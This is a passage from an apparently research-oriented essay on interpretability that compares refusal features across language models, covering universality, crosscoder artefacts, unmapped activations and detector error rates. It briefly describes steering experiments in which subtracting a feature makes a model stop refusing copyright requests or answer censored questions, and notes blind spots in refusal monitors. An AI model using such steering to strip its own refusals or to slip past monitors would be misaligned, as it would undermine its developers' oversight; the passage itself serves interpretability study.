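Researchers most often leave out the comparison with a rival definition of the same word. Suppose two definitions of refusal agree on 90 of 100 cases. A feature that perfectly matches the rival definition will then be 90 per cent accurate on the preferred one, which looks like success. Researchers can tell which definition the feature matches only from the ten cases where the two disagree, and ten is too few for a firm answer. They should therefore write test sets with many cases on which plausible definitions disagree, such as harmful requests that a model answers.

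### Related models are not independent cases

Even if a feature passes all these tests in ten models, the ten may not be independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the late 1880s, Edward Tylor presented correlations between customs of marriage and descent in about 350 societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of those societies had developed their customs independently, since some might have copied them from a common source. Linguists who compare languages have the same problem. French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese all inherited their feminine gender from Latin, so they count as only one case of a language developing a feminine gender.

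Language models are related in more ways than languages are. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Vicuna are both Llama models that were trained further, the first on text generated by DeepSeek-R1 and the second on conversations people had with ChatGPT. Even developers who train models from scratch use overlapping collections of web pages, which include text generated by earlier models, and most choose similar architectures.

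*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters determine which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes all use much the same circuit (a set of connected components that carries out a task), in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In models from other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. Someone who had tested only Qwen models could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the circuit was universal.

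A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence is lost. If the results for any two models have a correlation of ρ, then *n* models give an average only as precise as one from

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models count as 5.3 if ρ is 0.1, as 2.7 if it is 0.3 and as 1.8 if it is 0.5. Adding more models of the same sort hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 models when ρ is 0.3. The true correlation is unknown and probably differs between concepts. It may be especially high for refusal, since developers can copy one another's examples of how to refuse.

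Typologists allow for common descent when they choose their samples. Dryer, for instance, groups closely related languages into genera, counts genera instead of languages, and checks whether a pattern holds separately in each large region of the world. Researchers could similarly pick one model from each lineage, treating further-trained and distilled versions as relatives, and check whether the result holds separately for models with different architectures, main languages and sources of refusal examples. Models such as Pythia and OLMo are useful because their developers have published the training data, so researchers can measure how much it overlaps. It would also help to include a few close relatives. If the excess cases are similar within lineages and different between them, the similarity is probably inherited.

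Unlike anthropologists, interpretability researchers can also create new cases. McCann's nine copies of Pythia-70m are nine independent cases for the effect of random starting weights, but only one for the effect of training data. To vary the data, researchers could split a corpus into parts that share no documents and train a small model on each. They could also ask separate teams to write the refusal examples.

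Two versions of Llama may well have the same feature, and anyone who wants to monitor the next version can rely on that. But their common descent weakens the inference that unrelated models also have the feature, and the explanation that any capable network would learn it.

### The universality hypothesis

That explanation is close to the field's strongest claim that features recur across models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They deliberately stated the hypothesis in a strong form, and suggested that if it were true, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of visual features.

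The main example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is the curve detector, a unit in an image model that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. The paper shows which images activate these units in one model, InceptionV1, traces the weights that produce the response, and rebuilds the detectors by setting weights by hand. This supports the computation claim for InceptionV1, but doesn't show that other models compute the feature in the same way. For AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, the paper reports only that similar units seemed to appear, and it calls this evidence "anecdotal". It also explains that correlation wouldn't be enough to show that two features are the same, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. To distinguish them, researchers need near misses such as fur coats and hairless dogs.

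Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the hypothesis in networks small enough to analyse completely. In their main task, the network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must name the single reordering that has the same result as doing both. There are 120 reorderings. Mathematicians can represent each one by a matrix ρ (unrelated to the correlation above), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. According to the researchers, the networks do the following with reorderings *a* and *b*:

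1. Turn *a* and *b* into the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*).
3. Score each possible answer *c* by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), which is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

Several sets of matrices work this way. The simplest uses the number 1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. It rules out half of the 120 answers but can't distinguish among the other 60, so a network needs at least one other set.

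Chughtai and colleagues studied seven tasks of this kind, with two architectures and four random seeds for each. They concluded that every network used an algorithm of this family. But 50 networks trained on the main task with different seeds differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many sets they learned. The researchers therefore found evidence for weak universality, in which models follow common principles, and against strong universality, in which models learn the same features and circuits.

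Even the weak form was soon challenged. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and reported a different algorithm. In their account, neurons test whether a reordering belongs to a certain group, such as all those that put a certain object in a certain position, and the network combines many of these tests to find the answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both teams had overlooked part of the structure, and proposed an explanation that combines the two. They tested it by writing a program that uses the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, whereas the earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee for any. The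 new explanation may still be right for the other networks, but a weak guarantee leaves open what those networks do.

A similar dispute arose over modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. Networks place each number on a circle. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks then add the two angles (the "clock" algorithm), while others average the two points (the "pizza" algorithm). The table shows four pairs of hours whose sum is 4 on a 12-hour clock.

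| Pair | Clock: angle of the result | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 120° | 60° | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 120° | 60° | 0.87 |
| 0 and 4 | 120° | 60° | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | 120° | None | 0 |

Both algorithms can identify the sum, but researchers can tell them apart because the strength of the pizza signal depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The signal vanishes when the numbers sit at opposite points on a circle, so a network needs several circles to cover every pair.

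Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, applied tests of this kind to a network that Zhong's team had released as an example of the clock algorithm. Its first layer had the flat, disc-shaped arrangement of the pizza algorithm, and its responses depended on the distance between the numbers. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training. One architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first, produced a doughnut-shaped arrangement. They treat the disc as a flattened doughnut, so they count both arrangements as one class.

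*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with many of the same authors, unified the accounts at a more abstract level. It starts from the fact that remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In its account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates in roughly this way, and the network combines the sets. Clocks and pizzas would then be two implementations of one algorithm, much as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

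These results remove an apparent counterexample to universality, though only for one task and with evidence largely from one group. They also show that whether two networks perform the same computation depends on how finely we describe it. At a coarse enough level, any two networks that give the right answers do the same thing. A description therefore has to make predictions that would be false for a rival algorithm, such as whether the signal weakens for numbers that are far apart. Researchers should also choose the level of description before they compare the networks, because otherwise they can always switch to a coarser one when the details disagree.

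Language models are much harder to analyse, and there may not be one circuit per task to compare. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines 136 pairs of task variants across four tasks and three models. The two variants in a pair belong to the same task but differ in, for instance, sentence structure. A circuit found with one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other. So if two models appear to use different circuits, the cause may be a difference between the prompts.

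Later comparisons between larger models give mixed results. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* reports that pairs of vision models share a few hundred features that give 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. The method trains one set of features on both models, so, as with crosscoders, training may account for some of the sharing. Wilam found that two code models have separate circuitry for broadly the same constructs, but that the circuitry develops differently. For six Python constructs, including `import` and `break`, Qwen's circuits grow sharply at layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek's are nearly empty until layers 10 to 12. He concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for how they organise the computation. With only two models, he can't tell whether the difference comes from data, architecture or chance.

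### Would recurrence make a feature a natural kind?

If a feature did recur in many unrelated models, the case for calling it a natural kind would draw on an influential account by the philosopher Richard Boyd. He held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a biological species, for example, share many traits because of common ancestry and interbreeding, even if no trait is present in all of them. Biologists can therefore study some members and make predictions about the rest.

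On this view, the refusal features of different models would form a natural kind if they shared properties that the definition does not mention. For example, they might all lie close to features for inability and be separate from features for recognising harm. If the refusal features of three unrelated models had these properties, and researchers correctly predicted that a fourth model's would too, it would be hard to dismiss the category as an invention.

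The argument against is that researchers selected the cluster by how they defined the feature. They look for directions that separate refusals from answers, so the directions they find should be expected to promote words like "sorry". A definition can also group things that have little else in common. Jewellers call two minerals jade, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike and have the same uses but differ in chemical composition. Similarly, features in two models could detect and cause the same refusals but differ in every other way.

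This objection holds for any property that follows from the definition or the selection method. It is much weaker for properties that researchers did not use to find the feature, provided they also check whether a rival definition predicts those properties equally well.

We also need to know why the properties occur together. Biologists distinguish homologous organs, which have a common origin, from analogous organs, which have a common function but evolved separately. The human hand and the bat's wing are homologous, and they have the same basic arrangement of bones despite their different uses. Human and octopus eyes are analogous. Both focus light through a lens, but only the human eye has a blind spot where nerve fibres pass through the retina. We can therefore use homology to predict details among relatives, while analogy mostly helps us predict what the function requires.

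Refusal features in two versions of Llama are probably homologous, meaning that they share an origin. If unrelated models developed theirs separately, the features would be analogous. This would suggest that the task favours a certain solution, but it would not justify assuming that the details match. Whether two things are homologous can also depend on how they are described, as with the clock and pizza algorithms. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, because their common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly.

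The mechanism behind a recurring feature could also be a human convention. Haspelmath points out that chemistry has natural kinds, such as the elements, while economics has categories such as tax and income but, as far as he knows, no natural kinds. Curve detectors seem closer to elements, because photographs contain curved edges regardless of what developers want. Refusal may be closer to taxes, because developers decide which requests models should decline and train them to decline those requests. A refusal feature could recur reliably and support good predictions until developers changed their policies.

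The comparative concept is only a research tool, so recurrence would not make it a natural kind. But it may lead researchers to a natural kind with a different boundary. For example, people once identified acids by their sour taste, and chemists later found a better account based on how acids react, which also covers substances that nobody would taste. Similarly, if there is a natural kind close to refusal, it might include true statements of inability, which the shared definition leaves out.

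## What does the part left unmapped imply?

Even a successful mapping onto a shared definition leaves something out. The model's category may include cases outside the core or miss cases inside it. The model may also have features that match none of the definitions in use, and a dictionary may fail to reconstruct part of the activations.

| Remainder | Example | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases beyond the core | A direction computed from safety refusals also picks up true statements of inability | Excess, listed by kind of case |
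| Core cases that the category misses | A refusal-related latent is inactive on a request to build a bomb | 100 per cent minus coverage, listed by kind of case |
| Features that match no definition in use | A feature for refusing on copyright grounds, which nobody was looking for | Share of latents whose activity no definition predicts |
| Activation that the dictionary misses | About 17 per cent of the variance in four small language models | 1 minus explained variance |

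The bomb example comes from *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), which compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. One latent specific to the chat version had an activation of 47.9 when a user expressed dislike of French people, but zero when a user asked how to build a bomb. Another latent responded to requests for harmful instructions. A researcher who mistook the first latent, which responds to stereotypes, for "the refusal feature" would find low coverage, although other latents respond to the cases it misses.

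The last two measurements depend on the researchers' tools as well as on the model. A library of 1,036 definitions will leave fewer latents unmatched than a library of ten, and a larger dictionary usually reconstructs more of the activations.

### Four explanations for one remainder

A refusal feature that also picks up statements of inability could do so for any of four reasons, which predict different results.

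| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The extraction is noisy | The extra cases change from one extraction to the next | Repeat it with new prompts, seeds and judges |
| The definition is too narrow | Unrelated models include the same extra cases | Map the definition onto models that played no part in finding the remainder |
| The model draws the line elsewhere | One feature controls the extra cases and the core cases together | Ablate the feature and check both |
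| The model has no single category | Different features control different kinds of case | Extract a feature from each kind alone and test it on the others |

Noise is the easiest explanation to check. Suppose a test set has 60 non-core cases, and two extractions each put 15 of them in the category. Two random selections would share 15 × 15 ÷ 60 cases, or about four, on average. If the two extractions share 13, the excess is repeatable. The extractions should use prompts from different sources, because a flaw in shared prompts could cause the same mistakes in both.

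If the extra cases persist, ablation can show whether the model treats them as part of one category. For example, when Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction in the models they tested, the models still declined many incomplete or impossible requests. These models therefore seem to have at least partly separate mechanisms for different kinds of refusal, even though a single direction can respond to several of them.

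A shared-core definition is not true or false, so whether it is too narrow is partly a matter of choice. If many unrelated models group inability with refusal, a broader concept may be useful for some comparisons. But researchers should then add a second definition rather than rewrite the first, because a definition they keep adjusting to the models' categories will eventually fit whatever categories the models have.

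The same explanations apply to core cases that a category misses, except that the definition would be too broad instead of too narrow. Several explanations can be true at once.

### Features found in only one model

Features without a match in another model seem to be the clearest evidence that models have different categories. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) searched for such features with a modified crosscoder. They reserved some latents for each model and shared the rest between both. A reserved latent can help reconstruct only its own model's activations, so training no longer favours shared latents over exclusive ones.

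They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained further. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen models. Without steering, Qwen3-8B refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. They found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism, the view that the United States is uniquely superior.

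The researchers had expected ideological features because of earlier work, but the copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B surprised them. When they subtracted it, the model stopped refusing requests for copyrighted material, and when they added it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. But with the feature subtracted, the model rarely produced the actual copyrighted text and mostly made something up. Some of its normal refusals may therefore not meet the core definition of refusal, which requires that the model could have done what the user asked.

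To test whether a feature was exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models without using the crosscoder. They used the map to transfer the feature's direction to the other model, steered both models, and had a language model rate the similarity of the results from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the features described here scored 5, the maximum.

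A high score shows only that one map failed to carry the direction across, and the second model may still have such a direction. The researchers fitted the map to minimise its average error, so it could lose a direction that matters only in rare texts with little effect on that average. A more direct test would compute a direction in Llama from matched texts that support and criticise the party's positions, then steer Llama with it. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept.

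We also can't measure how much two models differ by counting exclusive latents, because the researchers choose that number before training. In the main experiments they reserved 5 per cent of the dictionary for these latents, and they report that most of them did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They also tested the method on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The method recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives, including concepts that both models had.

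The results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained the crosscoder for Llama and Qwen five times, with different seeds and numbers of reserved latents. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four, while narrower features, such as one for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. The broad feature is therefore unlikely to be an accident of training, but the evidence for the narrower ones is weaker.

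#### Exclusive features created by the training penalty

An ordinary crosscoder can make a common feature look exclusive. Minder and colleagues traced this to the L1 penalty, which earlier crosscoders used to keep most latents inactive:

penalty for a latent = activation × (length of its vector in the base model + length of its vector in the chat model)

Researchers had classed a latent as exclusive to the chat model when its vector in the base model had shrunk to almost nothing. The penalty can cause this even when the base model has the concept. In a simplified case, suppose the latent has an activation of 1, the concept has strength *s* in a model, and the training chooses the vector length *d* that minimises

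(*s* − *d*)² + 0.4*d*

The best length is *s* − 0.2, or zero if *s* is below 0.2. If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the vectors have lengths 0.8 and 0. The concept looks exclusive to the chat model, although it is only weaker in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept between two latents. If the vectors have length 1, the penalty for a shared latent is activation × (1 + 1). Two separate latents with the same activation, one for each model, each add a penalty of activation × 1, for the same total. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent.

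To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly exclusive latent's vector best fitted the base model's activations and how much best fitted the chat model's. The ratio of the two amounts is near 0 for an exclusive latent and near 1 for a shared one. They calculated this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, where a high ratio indicates decoupling, and for the part it misses, where a high ratio indicates shrinkage.

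The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, and most failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active instead of penalising their vectors. Two separate latents take up two of the limited places, while a single shared latent would take up one. Most of the latents that looked exclusive in this crosscoder passed the test. Jiralerspong and Bricken also used BatchTopK, so these two artefacts are less of a concern in their results than the false positives from reserving latents.

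#### Finding the cases that differ

We can't tell from a label such as "exclusive" which cases the other model treats differently. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a way to find these cases in image classifiers. The method extracts concepts from one network, then uses another network's activations to predict how strongly each concept is present in many image patches. In one comparison, the predictions were good for a concept for background sky but poor for one for a blue jay's tail.

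For a poorly predicted concept, they display the patches on which the prediction was much too high or much too low. This is more informative than comparing the highest-scoring patches, because the fitting procedure penalises errors on large values most heavily. The predicted and actual concepts can therefore have the same top images but be unrelated on all the others. They also predict each concept from its own network's activations, to see how much error the procedure produces by itself.

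Researchers could do the same with a refusal feature by listing the responses on which model B's activations predict far too much or too little of model A's feature. If most of these responses were statements of inability, the researchers would know what to test next. To check whether such differences matter, Kondapaneni and colleagues also replace a concept's actual strengths with the predicted ones and measure how much the first network's classifications change.

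### Activation that the dictionary leaves out

All of these methods examine features that researchers have extracted. A sparse autoencoder also leaves an error, the difference between the actual activation and its reconstruction. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

A linear function of the original activation typically predicted about half of the error vector's variance, and it predicted the error's size even better. A larger dictionary also did poorly on most of the texts that a small one reconstructed badly. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable part of the error includes features that the dictionary has not yet learned but a larger one might find.

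The rest of the error may be different in kind. In the middle layers, its size barely changed as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part reconstructed it worse than those trained on the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. It still affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so researchers can't dismiss it as noise.

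Later work suggests that the problem remains, since the separate dictionaries that Ognev and colleagues trained missed about 17 per cent of the variance. When they replaced the activations with these dictionaries' reconstructions, the models kept 96.3 per cent of their predictive performance, measured against a baseline with constant activations. The missing part therefore matters less for predicting ordinary text than its size suggests.

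The unmapped part may matter more for particular behaviours. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions moved from the chat model's normal ones. Replacing the reconstructed part with the chat model's version closed 59 per cent of this gap, and replacing the unreconstructed part instead closed slightly more. The figures can add up to more than 100 per cent because the researchers made the two replacements separately. At the start of a response, which often determines whether the model refuses, the reconstructed part was much more important and closed 78 per cent of the gap.

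A concept with no latent in the dictionary may still be present in the activations. Researchers can check by training a probe for the core definition on the dictionary's reconstruction error alone. If the probe separates core cases from near misses in new data, a mapping that relies only on the dictionary has missed part of what the model represents.

### Splitting a concept into situations

When categories only partly overlap, typologists can compare smaller concepts instead. Croft illustrates this with sentences about a person. Guaraní and Avar, a language of the Caucasus, both have verbal inflection and an inflected copula (a word like *is*), but use them for different things.

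| Form | Event: "She ran" | Property: "She is smart" | Object: "She is a doctor" | Location: "She is in the office" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaraní verbal inflection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Avar verbal inflection | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guaraní inflected copula | No | No | No | Yes |
| Avar inflected copula | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Linguists should treat each column as a separate comparative concept and record exactly where the Guaraní and Avar copulas agree, rather than ask whether the two are "the same." They call such a set of small concepts an etic grid. Some go further and use individual pictures or videos, so that each concept is a single situation that speakers describe.

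Typologists can also arrange the uses in a semantic map, placing uses next to each other if languages often express them in the same way. In the order shown here, each form covers an unbroken stretch of columns. A form used for events and objects but not for properties would break the pattern. If no such form turned up in a large sample of languages, typologists would have found a general fact about which uses share a form, without assuming a universal category of "copula".

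The same approach works for refusal. Each row of this invented grid covers 50 responses, and each entry is the share of those responses that a model's refusal category includes.

| Situation | In the core? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines because of physical harm | Yes | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Declines because of privacy | Yes | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Declines because of copyright | Yes | 90% | 22% | 88% |
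| Declines because of the operator's policy | Yes | 88% | 84% | 30% |
| Truthfully says that it is unable | No | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Answers normally | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Coverage of the core** | | **92.5%** | **73%** | **76%** |

Models B and C have nearly the same coverage but miss different situations. Model B's category mostly leaves out copyright refusals, while model C's mostly leaves out refusals based on the operator's policy, such as a shop assistant's refusal to discuss anything but orders. Researchers can investigate each gap separately, for example by checking whether model B has another feature that controls copyright refusals.

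With 50 responses per row, only the large differences are reliable. Model B's 22 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 13 to 35 per cent, which is far below the other two models' rates. But the difference between 4 and 10 per cent in the inability row could easily be due to chance.

A grid can still hide a boundary that cuts across its rows. If a category included only polite refusals, every row might show a middling percentage and none would show why. If researchers record each response separately, as the linguists do with pictures, they can look for groupings they did not think of in advance. They can also split any row with a middling result, for example by separating song lyrics from computer code, as long as enough cases remain in each part.

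### Does a remainder show that models have alien concepts?

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They argue that researchers need new words for machine concepts, because familiar words encourage them to see human concepts that aren't there. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". A new name would have reminded researchers that the unit's category probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

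Their best evidence comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. The concepts were new to expert players, so at least some of what AlphaZero represented had no established name.

Hewitt and colleagues also show how to create a word that a language model can use. They add an entry to the model's vocabulary and train only that entry's embedding. To capture which answers the model Gemma rates as good, they had it score several of its own answers to each request and trained the word on the best and worst. When they then asked for extremely "good" answers in this sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. Asked for an extremely "not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused to give one, which fits the low scores it often gave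 to refusals.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which few people would connect with brevity. The researchers call a word like this a "machine-only synonym", meaning that it affects the model's behaviour but makes little sense to people as a synonym.

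The deflationary reply is that researchers can describe unfamiliar categories in ordinary language, even if the descriptions are long. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but argue that long descriptions are impractical and hard to combine, much as English would suffer without the word "house". Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't show that anything is beyond human understanding. Linguists already capitalise the names of particular categories as a reminder that each belongs to one language. "The Gemma Refusal category" would similarly mark a category as belonging to one model, without suggesting anything alien.

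Languages also have categories with no counterpart in other languages. Haspelmath mentions the French Passé Surcomposé, a past tense with a doubled auxiliary, as in *elle l'a eu vue* ("she had seen her"). Most languages have nothing like it, but linguists can explain it in English. A feature that matches no shared definition may likewise be unusual but easy to describe. Nearly all the exclusive features that Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight have simple names, such as "copyright refusal".

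In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish unfamiliar machine concepts from "alien" ones. People can learn unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts matter to the model's computation, but nobody can effectively translate them into human terms. AlphaZero's concepts were unfamiliar, since the grandmasters learned them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that networks have few or no important alien concepts, but they state that they offer no argument for this.

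One weakness of the deflationary reply is that researchers mostly report features they can interpret. Jiralerspong and Bricken selected features partly by their automatic labels, so an untranslatable feature was unlikely to appear in the results. The comparison with French is also imperfect, because linguists and French speakers are all human.

An unmapped remainder alone can't settle whether a concept is alien, because noise, a narrow definition or several overlapping features would also leave one. A better test would start with a feature that reappears in repeated extractions and affects the network's behaviour. One group of people would study examples of the feature and write the best description they could, and another group would use it to predict the feature's activity on new cases. If their predictions were nearly as accurate as those from a second extraction of the same feature, the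 concept would be translatable. If long descriptions and extensive teaching failed, it would be a serious candidate for an alien concept, although a better teacher might still succeed.

### Is the remainder harmless?

The opposite mistake is to dismiss cases outside the core because the detector works well inside it. Jayabahu's two truth probes were both perfectly accurate when the model had to tell the truth, but only one still tracked the truth when the model had to report the opposite. No amount of testing on the truthful cases would have revealed this difference.

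The problem can be large even when a detector makes no obvious mistakes. Suppose a developer uses model A's refusal feature from the invented grid to count refusals, after testing it only on refusals and normal answers. It found 92.5 per cent of the refusals and raised no false alarms. The model then gives 10,000 answers in ordinary use:

| | Number of answers | Detector counts as refusals |
|---|---|---|
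| Refusals, equally divided among the four reasons | 200 | 185 |
| True statements of inability | 600 | 516 |
| Normal answers | 9,200 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **701** |

The developer would conclude that the model refuses 7 per cent of requests, when the true figure is 2 per cent. About three quarters of the supposed refusals are statements of inability, which the test set did not contain.

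A larger test set of the same kind would not help. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen cases, its error rate is probably below 1 per cent, but only for cases from the same source. Let *e* be the error rate on the tested kinds of case and *q* the share of cases in use that belong to other kinds. The overall error rate can then be as high as

(1 − *q*)*e* + *q*

If *e* is 1 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent, the limit is almost 6 per cent. The average could also look acceptable even if the detector failed on every untested case, and those cases might include the most dangerous ones.

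The same reasoning applies to activation that a dictionary leaves out. Ognev and colleagues' separate dictionaries preserved 96.3 per cent of predictive performance on ordinary text. If a behaviour occurs in one text out of 10,000, the reconstruction could lose it completely and barely change that figure.

Researchers can still show that a given remainder is harmless for a particular purpose. If people review every response the detector flags, the 516 statements of inability only waste the reviewers' time. But if the developer uses the count to decide whether to train the model to refuse less, those statements could lead to training that removes refusals the model should have kept.
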